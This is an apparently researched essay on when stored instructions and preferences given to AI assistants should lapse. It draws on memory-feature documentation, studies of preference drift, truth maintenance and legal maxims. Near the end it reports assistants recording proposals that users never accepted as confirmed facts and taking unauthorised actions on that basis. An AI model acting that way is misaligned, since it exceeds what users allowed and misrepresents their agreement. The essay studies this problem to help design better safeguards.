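# When standing instructions and stored preferences given to an AI should lapse

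## What standing instructions and stored preferences are, and how they go out of date

A *standing instruction* is a rule that the user gives once and the AI follows in later sessions until it ends, such as "Answer in metric units." A *stored preference* is a like, dislike, habit or constraint that the user stated or the system inferred, and that the system keeps and applies later, such as "the user is vegetarian." Either can go *stale*, which means that it was true or wanted when the system recorded it and no longer is.

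Few users go back to cancel an instruction they gave a year ago, so it matters when an instruction should *lapse*, meaning stop applying without anyone cancelling it. Courts and hospitals have long dealt with this problem in old wills, mandates and medical orders. AI assistants now raise it too, because they carry instructions across years of conversation and act on some of them while the user is doing something else.

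Bridget, an invented user, has a three-year-old son and an assistant with access to her calendar and her supermarket account. She gives it two instructions: "decline meetings before 10, because I take my son to nursery" and "spend up to $60 a week on groceries without asking". The first is a restriction with a stated reason, and the second is a permission with a limit but no reason. Neither has an end date. Her son will leave nursery in a year or two, and Bridget will probably not think to tell the assistant when he does.

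### The forms a lasting instruction takes

The best-known place to store such instructions is an assistant's *memory feature*, which saves information about a user and gives it to the model in later conversations. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps saved memories, which are separate entries that the user asked for or that ChatGPT added because they looked useful. It also builds a profile from past chats and shows the user a summary. The profile can change as ChatGPT revises what is worth remembering. Saved memories are more fixed, and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises users to choose them for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. This is good advice for a nut allergy, but following it for Bridget's nursery run would save a temporary arrangement in the more permanent store.

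Custom instructions are text that the user writes in the settings about what the assistant should know and how it should respond. Programmers use something similar called an *instruction file*, a text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. It might specify the command that runs the project's tests or a folder the agent should leave alone.

Scheduled tasks and standing permissions go further than saved memories because they lead to actions. A scheduled task runs once or repeats. Since August 2026, Plus and Pro users can also have a task start in response to an event, such as a new Gmail message, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). ChatGPT Work, an agent that OpenAI (2026) introduced in July for longer jobs across connected apps, lets the user approve important actions as it goes. A standing permission removes the need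 for approval for a whole class of actions, as Bridget's $60 permission does for groceries. A stale permission can therefore keep producing purchases that nobody checks, whereas a stale memory produces a poor answer that the user at least reads.

### How a stored item reaches the model

A language model does not carry anything from one conversation to the next by itself. Anything it appears to remember about a user is text that other software has added to its input. That text gets there in four steps: writing, storing, retrieving and inserting.

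AI systems write memory entries during or after a conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from 80 ChatGPT users, who had obtained their own data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT stores, updates and deletes these entries with an internal tool named "bio". The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found an explicit request behind only 84 entries, about 4%. ChatGPT made the other 96% without being asked. The search will have missed some requests that were phrased unusually, but too few to explain much of the gap. Most users therefore have entries they never asked for and may not know about, so they are unlikely to cancel them.

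More reassuringly, the same study found that 84% of the entries were directly based on what the user had told ChatGPT. But that figure measures accuracy when the entries were written. An entry that was accurate then can be wrong a year later, and some of the content looks likely to go out of date. For example, 52% of the entries held psychological information, which Dash and colleagues defined to include emotions, desires and intentions. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

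Storing an instruction or preference separates it from the conversation that gave it meaning. OpenAI explained in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, its announcement of the feature, that memories had no link to specific conversations and that deleting a chat left its memories in place. Other designs keep more of the history. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, memories are files, and a log shows which agent and session each one came from. The log helps a developer trace a bad entry, but it cannot show whether an entry that was good when stored has since gone out of date.

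Next, the software retrieves the items that seem relevant to the current request. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the answer; it does not search a user's whole history for every response. Many memory systems measure relevance by turning the request and each stored item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picking the items whose numbers are closest to the request's. But a relevant item may no longer be true. For example, an old address is just as relevant to a question about takeaway food as the current one.

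Finally, the software inserts the chosen items into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Custom instructions and instruction files usually skip retrieval and go in every time, whatever the subject. In *Why I Turned Off ChatGPT’s Memory*, Taylor (2026) reports that ChatGPT tried to make a basic website feature "as dope as possible" because his custom instructions included a Kanye West quotation. Taylor calls the slow build-up of stale preferences, errors and contradictions "context rot".

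The writing step tests whether an item seems worth keeping, and the retrieving step tests whether it fits the topic, but neither checks whether it still holds. The model then receives a sentence such as "Bridget declines meetings before 10", which reads the same after five years as after five minutes. The model may be able to work out that the sentence is out of date if the entry carries a date or the prompt contains later news, but otherwise it has no reason to doubt it.

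Deleting a stored item can also take several steps. The same fact may be in a saved memory, the summary, an old chat, a file and a connected app, and OpenAI tells users who want it gone to remove it from each. If a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats.

### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has since tried to add the missing check. Its account of the history, in *Dreaming*, begins with saved memories in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote these only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI says they tended to go stale and eventually became incorrect or irrelevant.

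In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of "dreaming", a background process that reads across many past chats and writes an updated description of the user. For a year it supplemented saved memories because it was not good enough to work alone. In January 2026 ChatGPT also became better at finding details from old chats, as Tom's Guide reported in *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. Better recall is useful, but it can also bring back outdated information, because old details are the most likely to have expired.

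OpenAI's June 2026 update built a new architecture on top of dreaming, and the company said one of its aims was to fix stale entries. The background process now revises entries as time passes. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and restaurant suggestions are once again for the user's home town.

OpenAI tested three abilities: recalling facts about the user, following the user's preferences, and answering correctly when the right answer changes over time. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reported the scores, but the 2024 score for the third ability appears only in AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*. That article is anonymous and wrongly states that OpenAI published no 2025 score, so it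 deserves less trust than the other two.

| Ability | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% (doubtful) | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Staying current improved most between 2025 and 2026, by about 23 percentage points, compared with 15 for recall and 16 for preferences, but it still failed about one time in four. The Singapore trip is also an easy case, because the entry gives a month and anyone with a calendar can tell that July has passed. Bridget's nursery rule has no date, and the event that ends it may never come up in a chat. Tests built around unannounced changes are less reassuring. *STALE* (2026) documents outdated facts about users that still shape what assistants do, and according to *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026), an assistant may follow the old version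 even after its memory holds the new one.

### Four causes of staleness

The simplest reason a stored entry goes out of date is that a fact changed. The trip ended, or the user moved house or changed jobs. The entry was true and is now false, which someone could in principle check. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes an entry that was wrong from the start. Grush ran a pretend stock investment with an AI for fun. Almost six months later, when Grush was planning real investments, the AI cited the fake holding and reported how much it had gained. The system had recorded a game as a fact, so an expiry rule would not have been the right fix.

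Sometimes an instruction still makes sense after the reason for it has gone. When Bridget's son starts school, the assistant can follow "decline meetings before 10" as easily as before, and the instruction can't become false because it doesn't describe anything. But it no longer helps Bridget, and only someone who knows why she gave it can tell. If the memory feature shortened her sentence to "no meetings before 10" and left out her reason, the assistant can't tell either.

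A stored preference can also go out of date because the person changed. Grush gives the example of a user whose religious beliefs shift. The assistant saves the new view but keeps the old one, and produces an awkward mix of the two. No outside event marks the end of the old view, so the assistant has to infer it from what the user says and does. That evidence may be ambiguous for months, often even to the user.

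The user may also have died. If Bridget dies, her grocery permission will keep working for as long as the payment card does. For every other kind of staleness, the simple remedy is to ask her. After her death, somebody else has to notice and decide, and that person may not know the instruction exists.

These causes can overlap. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to return only peer-reviewed work, which felt responsible at the time. Much of the most useful material on AI and education then began to appear as preprints and as white papers from AI companies, and for months the rule, a single line near the top of a memory file, excluded all of it. The field had changed, which removed the reason for the rule. Illingworth, whose outlook had also changed, attributes the original rule partly to a mood in which restriction felt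 like rigour.

### Two ways to be wrong

Illingworth's tool made the first of two possible errors by applying an outdated rule. No error message appeared, and the only symptom was missing papers. Colleagues kept emailing work that the tool should have found, and Illingworth took this as a sign of being well connected before thinking to open the file. When a rule filters things out, the user doesn't see the items that would show the rule is out of date. Bridget's rule would cause the same problem, since she would never see the 9:30 meetings that her assistant declined.

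A system that tries hard to keep its memory current is more likely to make the opposite error and drop a rule that still applies. After the June 2026 update, users complained in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread that the user Deltarune started on OpenAI's forum. One had deliberately saved writing frameworks and workflows, and now found the rules "either partially recalled or completely missing". Another feared that a summary would reduce detailed notes on health and medication to a line about insomnia and sleeping pills. A forum representative replied that the summary was not meant to replace saved memories, and users with the option can switch back to the older list. These complaints come from people who chose to post, so they do not show how common the problem is, but *STALE* also warns that faulty updates may lead assistants to overrule preferences that are still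 valid.

Reducing the number of outdated instructions an assistant keeps tends to increase the number of current ones it drops, and vice versa, unless it gets better at telling the two apart. Which error matters more depends on the instruction. If the assistant wrongly drops Bridget's meeting rule, she gets a 9 o'clock call during the nursery run and finds out that day. If it wrongly keeps the rule, she loses meetings for months without knowing. With the groceries, she would only have to spend a few seconds answering a question if the assistant wrongly dropped the permission, but wrongly keeping it could cost her up to $3,120 a year.

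## How fast preferences and circumstances change

How long an assistant can rely on an old instruction depends on how often instructions of that kind stop being true or wanted. The *change rate*, λ, is the average number of times this happens per year. An instruction lasts ten years on average if λ is 0.1 and six months if λ is 2.

Researchers usually report the share of people whose answer or situation was the same after some period, and rarely report λ itself. If the risk of change is constant, the share S that still holds after t years is S = e^(−λt), so λ = −ln(S)/t. For example, if 80% of people still hold a preference two years after stating it, λ is −ln(0.8)/2, or about 0.11 a year. The formula also assumes that a changed preference does not change back. Real data often break both assumptions.

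### Drift in what people watch, buy and read

The largest body of evidence comes from recommender systems, the software that picks films, songs or products for a user, because these systems log years of behaviour. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) used more than 100 million dated film ratings from Netflix. Letting the model account for time cut its typical error from about 0.891 stars to 0.880. Koren also tried giving old ratings less weight, but predictions were best with no such discount. Users' tastes had changed, but their old ratings still held useful information.

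*Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a study from Spotify, tested a model that was trained on music and podcast listening up to the start of 2022 and not updated after that. The model's accuracy at predicting what users would play next fell by about 8% after a month, 12% after a year and 31% after three years. If accuracy had kept falling by 8% a month, it would have dropped by about 63% in a year. The actual loss was far smaller, so much of the early drop probably came from things that change quickly and then matter little, such as new releases.

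The decline is slower in shopping data. *WASP* (2026) scored how similar in meaning Amazon reviews by the same person were. The average score was 0.488 for reviews written less than a week apart and 0.438 for reviews more than two years apart. The paper also measured how well a language model predicted a user's later reviews when given different parts of their history. The oldest part gave about 36% of the benefit of the most recent part. In the same test with academics' paper abstracts, predictions using the oldest papers were slightly worse than predictions using no history, perhaps because academics move to new topics.

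The search filters Airbnb guests use change much faster. *SIFT* (Dabriwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared each guest's searches in two twelve-month periods, matched by season. In the second period, 60–65% of guests had a different most-used filter, which gives a λ of 0.9 to 1.05. Some of these guests' lives had probably changed. One went from never using the crib filter to using it more than any other. But a guest who searches for a pool one year and a desk the next may just be taking a different kind of trip.

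*Trait, Not State* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) found almost no decline in how well old profiles predicted readers' choices on Glasp, a tool for highlighting passages on web pages. The study built a profile from each reader's first six months, froze it, and tested whether it picked out that reader's later choices better than the profiles of readers with similar interests did. After 6 to 12 months, the frozen profile had the same advantage as in its first month (a ratio of 1.00, with a 95% interval of 0.85 to 1.18). After two years the ratio was 0.83, but with only 65 readers the drop could be chance.

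The Glasp result deserves attention because Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared each reader's choices with articles that other people highlighted in the same period, so a change in what was available to read would not be mistaken for a change in taste. The sample is a weakness, since only 405 of the 191,223 user records they scanned had a long enough history to qualify. Readers who lost interest in their old subjects may also have left Glasp, in which case they would be missing from the sample.

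How long old data stays useful also varies between services and people. *Revisiting Temporal Link Prediction through Structural Proximity* (2026) found that predictions for Reddit worked best with the entire history, while predictions for the music site LastFM worked better with most of it discarded. *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,000 users of one video platform. It labelled users "explorers" if nothing in the last 10% of their viewing had appeared in the first 80%. About 18% were explorers and the rest were habitual viewers.

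For habitual viewers, a plain average of everything they had watched predicted later viewing best, and treating recent viewing separately made little difference. For explorers, a language model's summary of broad themes worked better, improving a measure of ranking quality by 32%. So the theme of an old preference may still be a useful guide when the specific titles no longer are.

Sabouri and colleagues could label users only after seeing what they watched next, so these labels would not let an assistant choose λ for each user in advance. Explorers also tended to have shorter histories, and someone with 20 viewings has only two in the final tenth, so some "explorers" may be light users with no repeats by chance. A taste for novelty also doesn't necessarily mean unstable taste. In *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), a study of users of the streaming service Deezer, listeners with a high interest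 in unfamiliar music had preferences about as stable as everyone else's.

### Why behaviour is a poor measure of a changed wish

Clicks and purchases depend on much more than what a person wants. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) lists several reasons why film ratings shift over time, and only one of them, changing tastes, is a change in the user's preferences. The others are changes in the films on offer, the season, the person using the account and the recommender system.

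The season alone can visibly change what people choose. Weile and Sekara (2025), in *Predictable Drifts in Collective Cultural Attention*, analysed 136 million loans from Danish public libraries. The mix of books borrowed changed at a nearly constant rate from month to month, with an extra jump each winter as Christmas titles came and went. A system with data only from October to December would record a large change in taste, most of which would be gone by February.

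A single signal is also ambiguous. In *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test of personal assistants built on social media records, nearly 64% of the recorded events were posts that a user skipped. The paper notes that a skip may mean dislike, or that the user was busy or distracted, so it draws no conclusion from a single one. Repetition causes a different problem, because people get tired of a song they have played too often, as *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) notes, but may still like the artist.

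Passing moods add further variation. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took three Reddit posts by each of 1,667 users, with each user's posts coming from different communities, and had GPT-4o estimate the writer's personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk. Between 72% and 74% of the variation was between posts by the same person rather than between people. An assistant that rewrote a user's profile after every anxious message would mostly be recording moods.

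However, the 72–74% is probably too high as an estimate of mood because it includes measurement error, as *Personas Are Not People* (2026) also observes. The error may be large, since the two methods Harry and colleagues used to score each trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. They argue that noise can't explain the result, because the split was similar across all 26 traits and the differences between communities made sense. The study compares settings and does not follow people through time, so it gives no value of λ.

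Bridget's supermarket account shows how this could go wrong. If her mother stays for three weeks and does the ordering, the shopping will look like another person's, even though Bridget has not changed her mind about the $60 permission. But if Bridget starts buying nappies again, that may be the first sign of a real change that she has not mentioned.

### How stable stated preferences are

The closest evidence on standing instructions comes from *PRISM-X* (2026). It showed 530 people what they had written in their own words in 2023 about how an AI should behave. About 22 months after writing their answers, 488 of them (92%) agreed that the answers still represented their preferences. This gives a λ of about 0.045 per year, or an average life of 22 years.

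That is probably too optimistic for most instructions. People find it easier to agree with their old answers than to find fault with them, and the question was about general principles and traits, which should last longer than a rule about Tuesday meetings. People are less consistent when they have to choose again from scratch. In *DRACULA* (2026), 18 users chose which actions they wanted an AI research agent to take, then chose again for the same queries five months later. The overlap between the two sets of choices was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement, and ranged from 0.43 to 0.95 across users.

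Economists find a similar gap in stability between what people say and what they choose. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested 1,507 adults on 39 measures of risk-taking and retested 109 of them after six months. People's descriptions of their attitude to risk were much more stable than their choices in gambling tasks. Chuang and Schechter (2015) followed households in rural Paraguay and found that survey answers about social preferences such as trust were fairly stable over several years, while results from experimental games were not. Meier and Sprenger (2015) studied time preferences, meaning how much people favour money now over money later, and found that the overall pattern in a group stayed the same over two years, although some individuals changed.

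Some of this instability is noise in the answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people the same moral questions repeatedly, and they were less consistent on the ones they found difficult. A person who is almost indifferent between two options may switch from one day to the next without any change of mind.

Noise in the ratings matters when interpreting *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), one of the few studies of everyday preferences around life events. Over 13 weeks, 160 people rated 52 preferences, such as spicy food and taking risks, every two weeks. They also named a new experience they had planned and, before and after it, rated six preferences it might affect. After 17.5% of these experiences, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

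The result depends heavily on the threshold for a change. The share of events rises to 46% with a threshold of two points and falls to 7% with four. Li and colleagues also do not subtract the movement that would have occurred without the event. Their figures roughly imply that each of the six preferences had about an 8% chance of a large move per event. With an event every two weeks, λ would be about 2, more than forty times the value from *PRISM-X*, so much of the movement was probably noise or a temporary reaction. The sample was also unusual, as 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

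### The end-of-history illusion

An assistant could ask users how long they expect a preference to last, but people may be poor judges of this. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play now.

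The main criticism is that the method compares predictions with memories, and memories may exaggerate past change. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule this out using a separate survey that had measured people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. The measured change was similar to what people remembered and larger than what they predicted. But any noisy questionnaire will show some change between two sittings, even if the person hasn't changed.

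A second problem is that someone can expect to change without knowing in which direction. If Bridget thinks she may become either more or less outgoing, her best single guess is her present score. The researchers would record that guess as a prediction that she won't change.

People also do well at some predictions about themselves. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), users of the film site MovieLens guessed how they would rate films they had not yet seen. When they rated the films at least six months later, their guesses correlated with their ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.37 for the better of two recommender systems. However, the recommenders were better at ranking films after 90 days, in a comparison with only 27 users. Guessing one's reaction to a film is also easier than guessing how one's life will look in ten years. It seems reasonable to treat a user's own estimate of how long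 a preference will last as useful evidence, though the estimate is probably too long.

### Estimating λ from life changes

Official statistics are a better guide for instructions that depend on circumstances. In the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey for 2021, 8.4% of people had moved house in the previous year, which gives a yearly rate of change of λ = −ln(0.916), or about 0.09. The Bureau's larger American Community Survey put the figure at 12.8%, which gives a λ of about 0.14, so the rate is uncertain even for a simple fact such as an address.

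The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in January 2024 about 22% of employees had been with their employer for a year or less, which gives a λ of about 0.25. This estimate is rough because it includes people starting their first job and misses second job changes within the year.

A married person's risk of divorce is higher than the overall divorce rate. The US National Center for Health Statistics reported 2.4 divorces per 1,000 people in 2022, but that population includes children and single adults. Each divorce involves two people, and about 40% of the population is married, so the risk for a married person is about 12 in 1,000 a year.

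| What might change | Evidence | λ per year | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage (by divorce) | National Center for Health Statistics | 0.012 | 80 years |
| General instructions to an AI | *PRISM-X* | 0.045 | 22 years |
| Home address | Census Bureau | 0.09–0.14 | 7–11 years |
| Employer | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 0.25 | 4 years |
| Most-used search filter | Dabriwal and colleagues | 0.9–1.05 | 1 year |

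These values differ by a factor of about 80, so a memory feature that used a single rate for everything would be badly wrong about most of it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI memory, reaches the same conclusion. Some systems use several rates, but designers may choose them for purposes other than estimating how fast things change. The system in *Fortunate Recall* (2026) lets memories about preferences and habits fade with a half-life of six days, or a λ of about 44 a year. That rate may be sensible for deciding which memories to bring up first, but as an estimate of how fast preferences change, it would be about a thousand times the *PRISM-X* rate.

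When an instruction depends on several circumstances that change independently, their rates of change add up. A new home or a new job could alter Bridget's nursery run. With the lower figure for moving, the combined λ is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, which means a 29% chance that at least one happens within a year. The true chance is probably a little lower, since people often move because of a job. These rates are also national averages, and groups differ widely. Renters, for instance, move much more often than homeowners.

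Bridget's rule will most likely end when her son starts school. He has almost no chance of starting next month and is almost certain to have started within two years. A constant λ does not fit this case because it would assign the same risk to every month, even though the school calendar already gives the date.

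## Recording the reason, scope and end condition with the instruction

Bridget's assistant can use the school calendar only if it knows that her meeting rule is related to nursery. The best time to find that out is when she gives the rule, because she knows the reason then and can state it in half a sentence, whereas the assistant would have to guess a year later.

### What to write down

A useful record has six parts: the user's exact words, the date, the source, the reason, the scope and the end condition. For the nursery rule, the assistant might write:

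| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | "decline meetings before 10, because I take my son to nursery" |
| Date | 14 September 2026 |
| Source | Bridget typed it herself |
| Reason | The nursery run; she did not say whether this is the only reason |
| Scope | Work meetings on weekdays (the assistant's guess) |
| End condition | Her son leaves nursery (the assistant's inference from the reason) |

The assistant should mark its guesses as guesses. Bridget did not say whether a 9:30 dentist appointment counts as a meeting, or whether the rule applies in weeks when the nursery is closed. For the grocery permission, the assistant would have to write "none given" rather than "none" under both reason and end condition, since she probably had a reason and didn't mention it.

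An assistant can keep such a record without asking six questions each time. Software can save the words, date and source automatically, and Bridget volunteered her reason for the nursery rule. For the groceries, asking her just whether anything would make her want to stop would supply most of the missing information.

### Letting a rule fall with its reason

If the record links a rule to its reason, software can withdraw the rule when the reason no longer holds. According to McAllester's *Truth Maintenance* (1990), Jon Doyle described such a program in a 1978 master's thesis at MIT. He published it in 1979 as a *truth maintenance system*. It runs alongside another program and stores one or more justifications for each statement that program holds. A simple justification is a list of other statements. A statement is "in" if every statement on at least one of its lists is in, and "out" otherwise.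 "Out" means only that the program has no current grounds for the statement, which may still be true.

Suppose Bridget later agrees with her employer to start work at 10, because she takes evening calls with a team in California. The meeting rule now has two reasons, either of which would be enough on its own. She has also asked for a reminder at 8:15 to pack the nursery bag, and that request has only one reason.

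| Event | Nursery run | Late start at work | Decline meetings before 10 | Bag reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridget agrees her new hours | in | in | in | in |
| Her son starts school | out | in | in | out |
| Her hours move back to 9 | out | out | out | out |

When her son starts school, the program marks the nursery run as out and re-examines everything that relied on it. The bag reminder has no other justification, so it goes out too. Her late start still justifies the meeting rule, so that rule stays in until her hours change. A program that deleted everything linked to nursery would have dropped the meeting rule too early.

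Doyle also let a justification depend on some statement being out. The nursery run could rest on "her son is enrolled" being in and "the nursery is closed" being out. If the nursery closes for August, the program marks the bag reminder out, then marks it in again when the nursery reopens, without Bridget asking again. The program can suspend the reminder this way because it keeps the reminder's justification on file while the reminder is out.

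Doyle's program also did not allow two statements to be justified only by each other. This matters for assistants because their own actions can produce evidence. After an assistant has declined Bridget's morning invitations for a year, a memory feature might infer from her empty mornings that she dislikes early meetings. If that inference then counted as a reason for the rule, the rule would remain in force after both real reasons were gone. The program can detect this circularity only if someone has recorded that the mornings were empty because of the rule.

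A truth maintenance system works out the consequences of a change, such as Bridget's son starting school, only after something else reports it. It also treats the recorded reasons as the only ones.

### Goals held relative to a condition

Philosophers and computer scientists reached a similar idea by asking when an agent may give up a goal. Cohen and Levesque open *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) with a household robot that is sent for a beer and brings it even after its owner says "never mind". The robot is too committed, and they set out to define how committed it should be.

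In their basic definition, an agent with a persistent goal p keeps it until the agent believes that p is now true or that p can never be true. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe such an agent as "fanatically committed". The relativized version adds a condition, q, and the agent may drop the goal after coming to believe any one of three things:

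- p (the goal has been achieved)
- □¬p (the goal will never be achieved)
- ¬q (the condition no longer holds)

The third exit matters more for standing instructions than for errands. The robot's job ends when the beer arrives. But the assistant never finishes declining early meetings, and declining them will always be possible, so without a q it would go on declining them forever.

"Bridget still wants this" is always the right choice for q, but the assistant cannot check it without asking her. "Her son attends nursery" is much easier to check, but it is only a proxy for what she wants and may be a poor one.

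### The maxim on ceased reasons

The legal maxim *cessante ratione legis, cessat et ipsa lex* means "when the reason of the law ceases, so does the law itself". In *Perry v. Inhabitants of Town of Lincolnville* (1950), Maine's highest court applied it to an old rule that taxpayers had to bring their property lists to the assessors in person. The rule dated from a time when many communities had no mail service. In *Flores-Haro v. Slade* (2016), a federal court in Oregon gave the simpler example of a reduced speed limit near a school that later stops being a school.

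California added the maxim to its Civil Code in 1872, as Section 3510. But the code's *Maxims of Jurisprudence* begin with a warning that they are meant to help people apply the rest of the code justly and do not qualify it. Californians therefore can't disregard a statute merely because they think its purpose no longer exists.

A rule may have a second justification. Under the old common law, marriage revoked a woman's will because a wife had no power to change it afterwards. In 1889 the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine held that the rule no longer made sense, since the legislature had given married women that power. But the court noted that England had by then made marriage revoke the wills of both men and women. English lawmakers evidently had another reason for the rule, probably to protect the new spouse.

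Even when everyone agrees that a rule is outdated, it may matter who ends it. English courts long gave judgments only in sterling, and the House of Lords confirmed this rule in 1961, but in the 1970s the Court of Appeal stopped following it. In *Miliangos v George Frank (Textiles) Ltd* (1975), sterling had fallen, so a judgment in Swiss francs was worth about £18,000 more to the Swiss yarn seller. The House of Lords allowed that judgment, but Lord Wilberforce insisted that only the House could review its own decisions. Like the Court of Appeal, an assistant may be right that a rule is outdated but lack the authority to end it.

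### Why not reopen the reasons every time

The main argument against the maxim is that a rule is useful partly because people don't keep revisiting its reasons. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives the example of a "No dogs allowed" sign, put up to prevent annoyance because dogs often cause it. The rule excludes some dogs that wouldn't annoy anyone, and it doesn't exclude some children who would. According to DeCew's review of his work, Schauer thinks such a generalisation becomes a rule when it is "entrenched", meaning that it controls the decision even when its own justification supports a different one.

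In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer defends rules as a way of dividing power between decision-makers. A waiter who may decide whether each dog is likely to be annoying has taken over a decision the restaurant owner wanted to make once. Bridget may feel the same about her assistant. The less she trusts its judgement about which 9 o'clock meetings are worth attending, the more she gains from a rule it simply follows.

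Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, explained rules through *exclusionary reasons*, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Colin promises his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when deciding about the boy's education. The school fees are still a reason against a private school, but the promise rules out acting on it. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) quotes Raz's view that such reasons are crucial for understanding promises, orders, authority and certain rules.

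Himma (2024) disputes this account in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, arguing that exclusionary reasons have no role in deliberation that other reasons couldn't fill. The practical advice for an assistant doesn't depend on who is right. Rocchè, in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, connects Raz's idea with theories that say people sometimes do better if they don't try to work out the best action each time. The assistant could likewise do better by following Bridget's rule, whether or not the rule gives it an exclusionary reason.

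A recorded end condition answers much of this objection. The assistant can check whether Bridget's son has left nursery without asking whether she would be better off accepting this 9:30 meeting, which would reopen the whole decision that the rule exists to keep closed. Some conditions are even easier to check, as with rules in instruction files that are really descriptions of code. Others need more judgement, as when a court decides whether a contract's purpose has been frustrated.

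But the stated reason may be incomplete or untrue. Bridget may dislike early meetings and find the nursery run easier to mention, especially if the assistant passes her reason on to colleagues. In that case, she will still want to avoid early meetings after her son starts school. Unless she said that nursery was the only reason, it is better for the assistant to ask her about the rule when nursery ends than to drop it silently.

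### Whether language models drop what has lost its support

Most assistants have no truth maintenance system and rely on a language model to work out what follows when a reason no longer holds. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open-weight models on this. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model picks B. The researchers then withdraw B's priority and ask again. The answer should change in half the cases, where another candidate has the highest score, and stay the same in the other half, where B does.

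All the models chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay. They often treated the loss of one reason for choosing B as a reason against B. Letting them reason briefly before answering raised the second figure to 74.5%. In two sets of logic problems, models also too often dropped answers they should have kept, but in a test of tracking events they made slightly more mistakes when the answer should have changed.

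Telling the models to review the remaining evidence hardly helped. Across the four tasks, it raised accuracy on answers that should stay the same by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a general request to be accurate. Training on examples of the same task produced average gains of 32 to 53 points, but training on the candidate task added only 2 to 6 points on the others.

The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the best current systems may do much better. Results also varied widely among the small models. On the candidate task, when the answer should stay the same, Llama-3.1-8B was right 91% of the time and Qwen3-14B only 17%. Still, this mistake would hurt Bridget if she told her assistant that the nursery run was over, because her late start would still justify the meeting rule. *STALE* found the opposite mistake when users do not announce a change,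 with assistants continuing to act on outdated facts. A model may therefore react too much to changes the user states and too little to changes it has to infer.

### Proposals that become instructions

All of this assumes that the record was right, and assistants often save things the user never agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a lasting arrangement, such as declining all cold sales pitches. In one version the user accepts, and in another the user moves on without answering. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. It gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so an assistant that always acts or always asks scores zero.

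The researchers tried four inexpensive models with several memory systems, and the best combination got 23% of these pairs right. They also tested arrangements that the user had accepted only for certain situations. The assistant had to act within the agreed scope and ask outside it, and the best score was 43%. Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, also stored proposals that the user had not accepted, and they recorded 86% to 100% of these as confirmed information or facts about the user.

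Models still made errors when they had the full conversation, and in 71% of those cases they had the evidence they needed. Chen and colleagues got better results with a separate ledger that lists each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, and a check before any consequential action. With one memory system and the Qwen model, the share of correct pairs rose from 21% to 51%, and unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8%.

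The ledger is close to the record proposed above, but it doesn't include a reason or an end condition. Real conversations will be harder to record than these scenarios. In a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, users accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and did not respond to another 24%, so the assistant may have to ask before it can record the source.

### A wish for brevity that removes warnings

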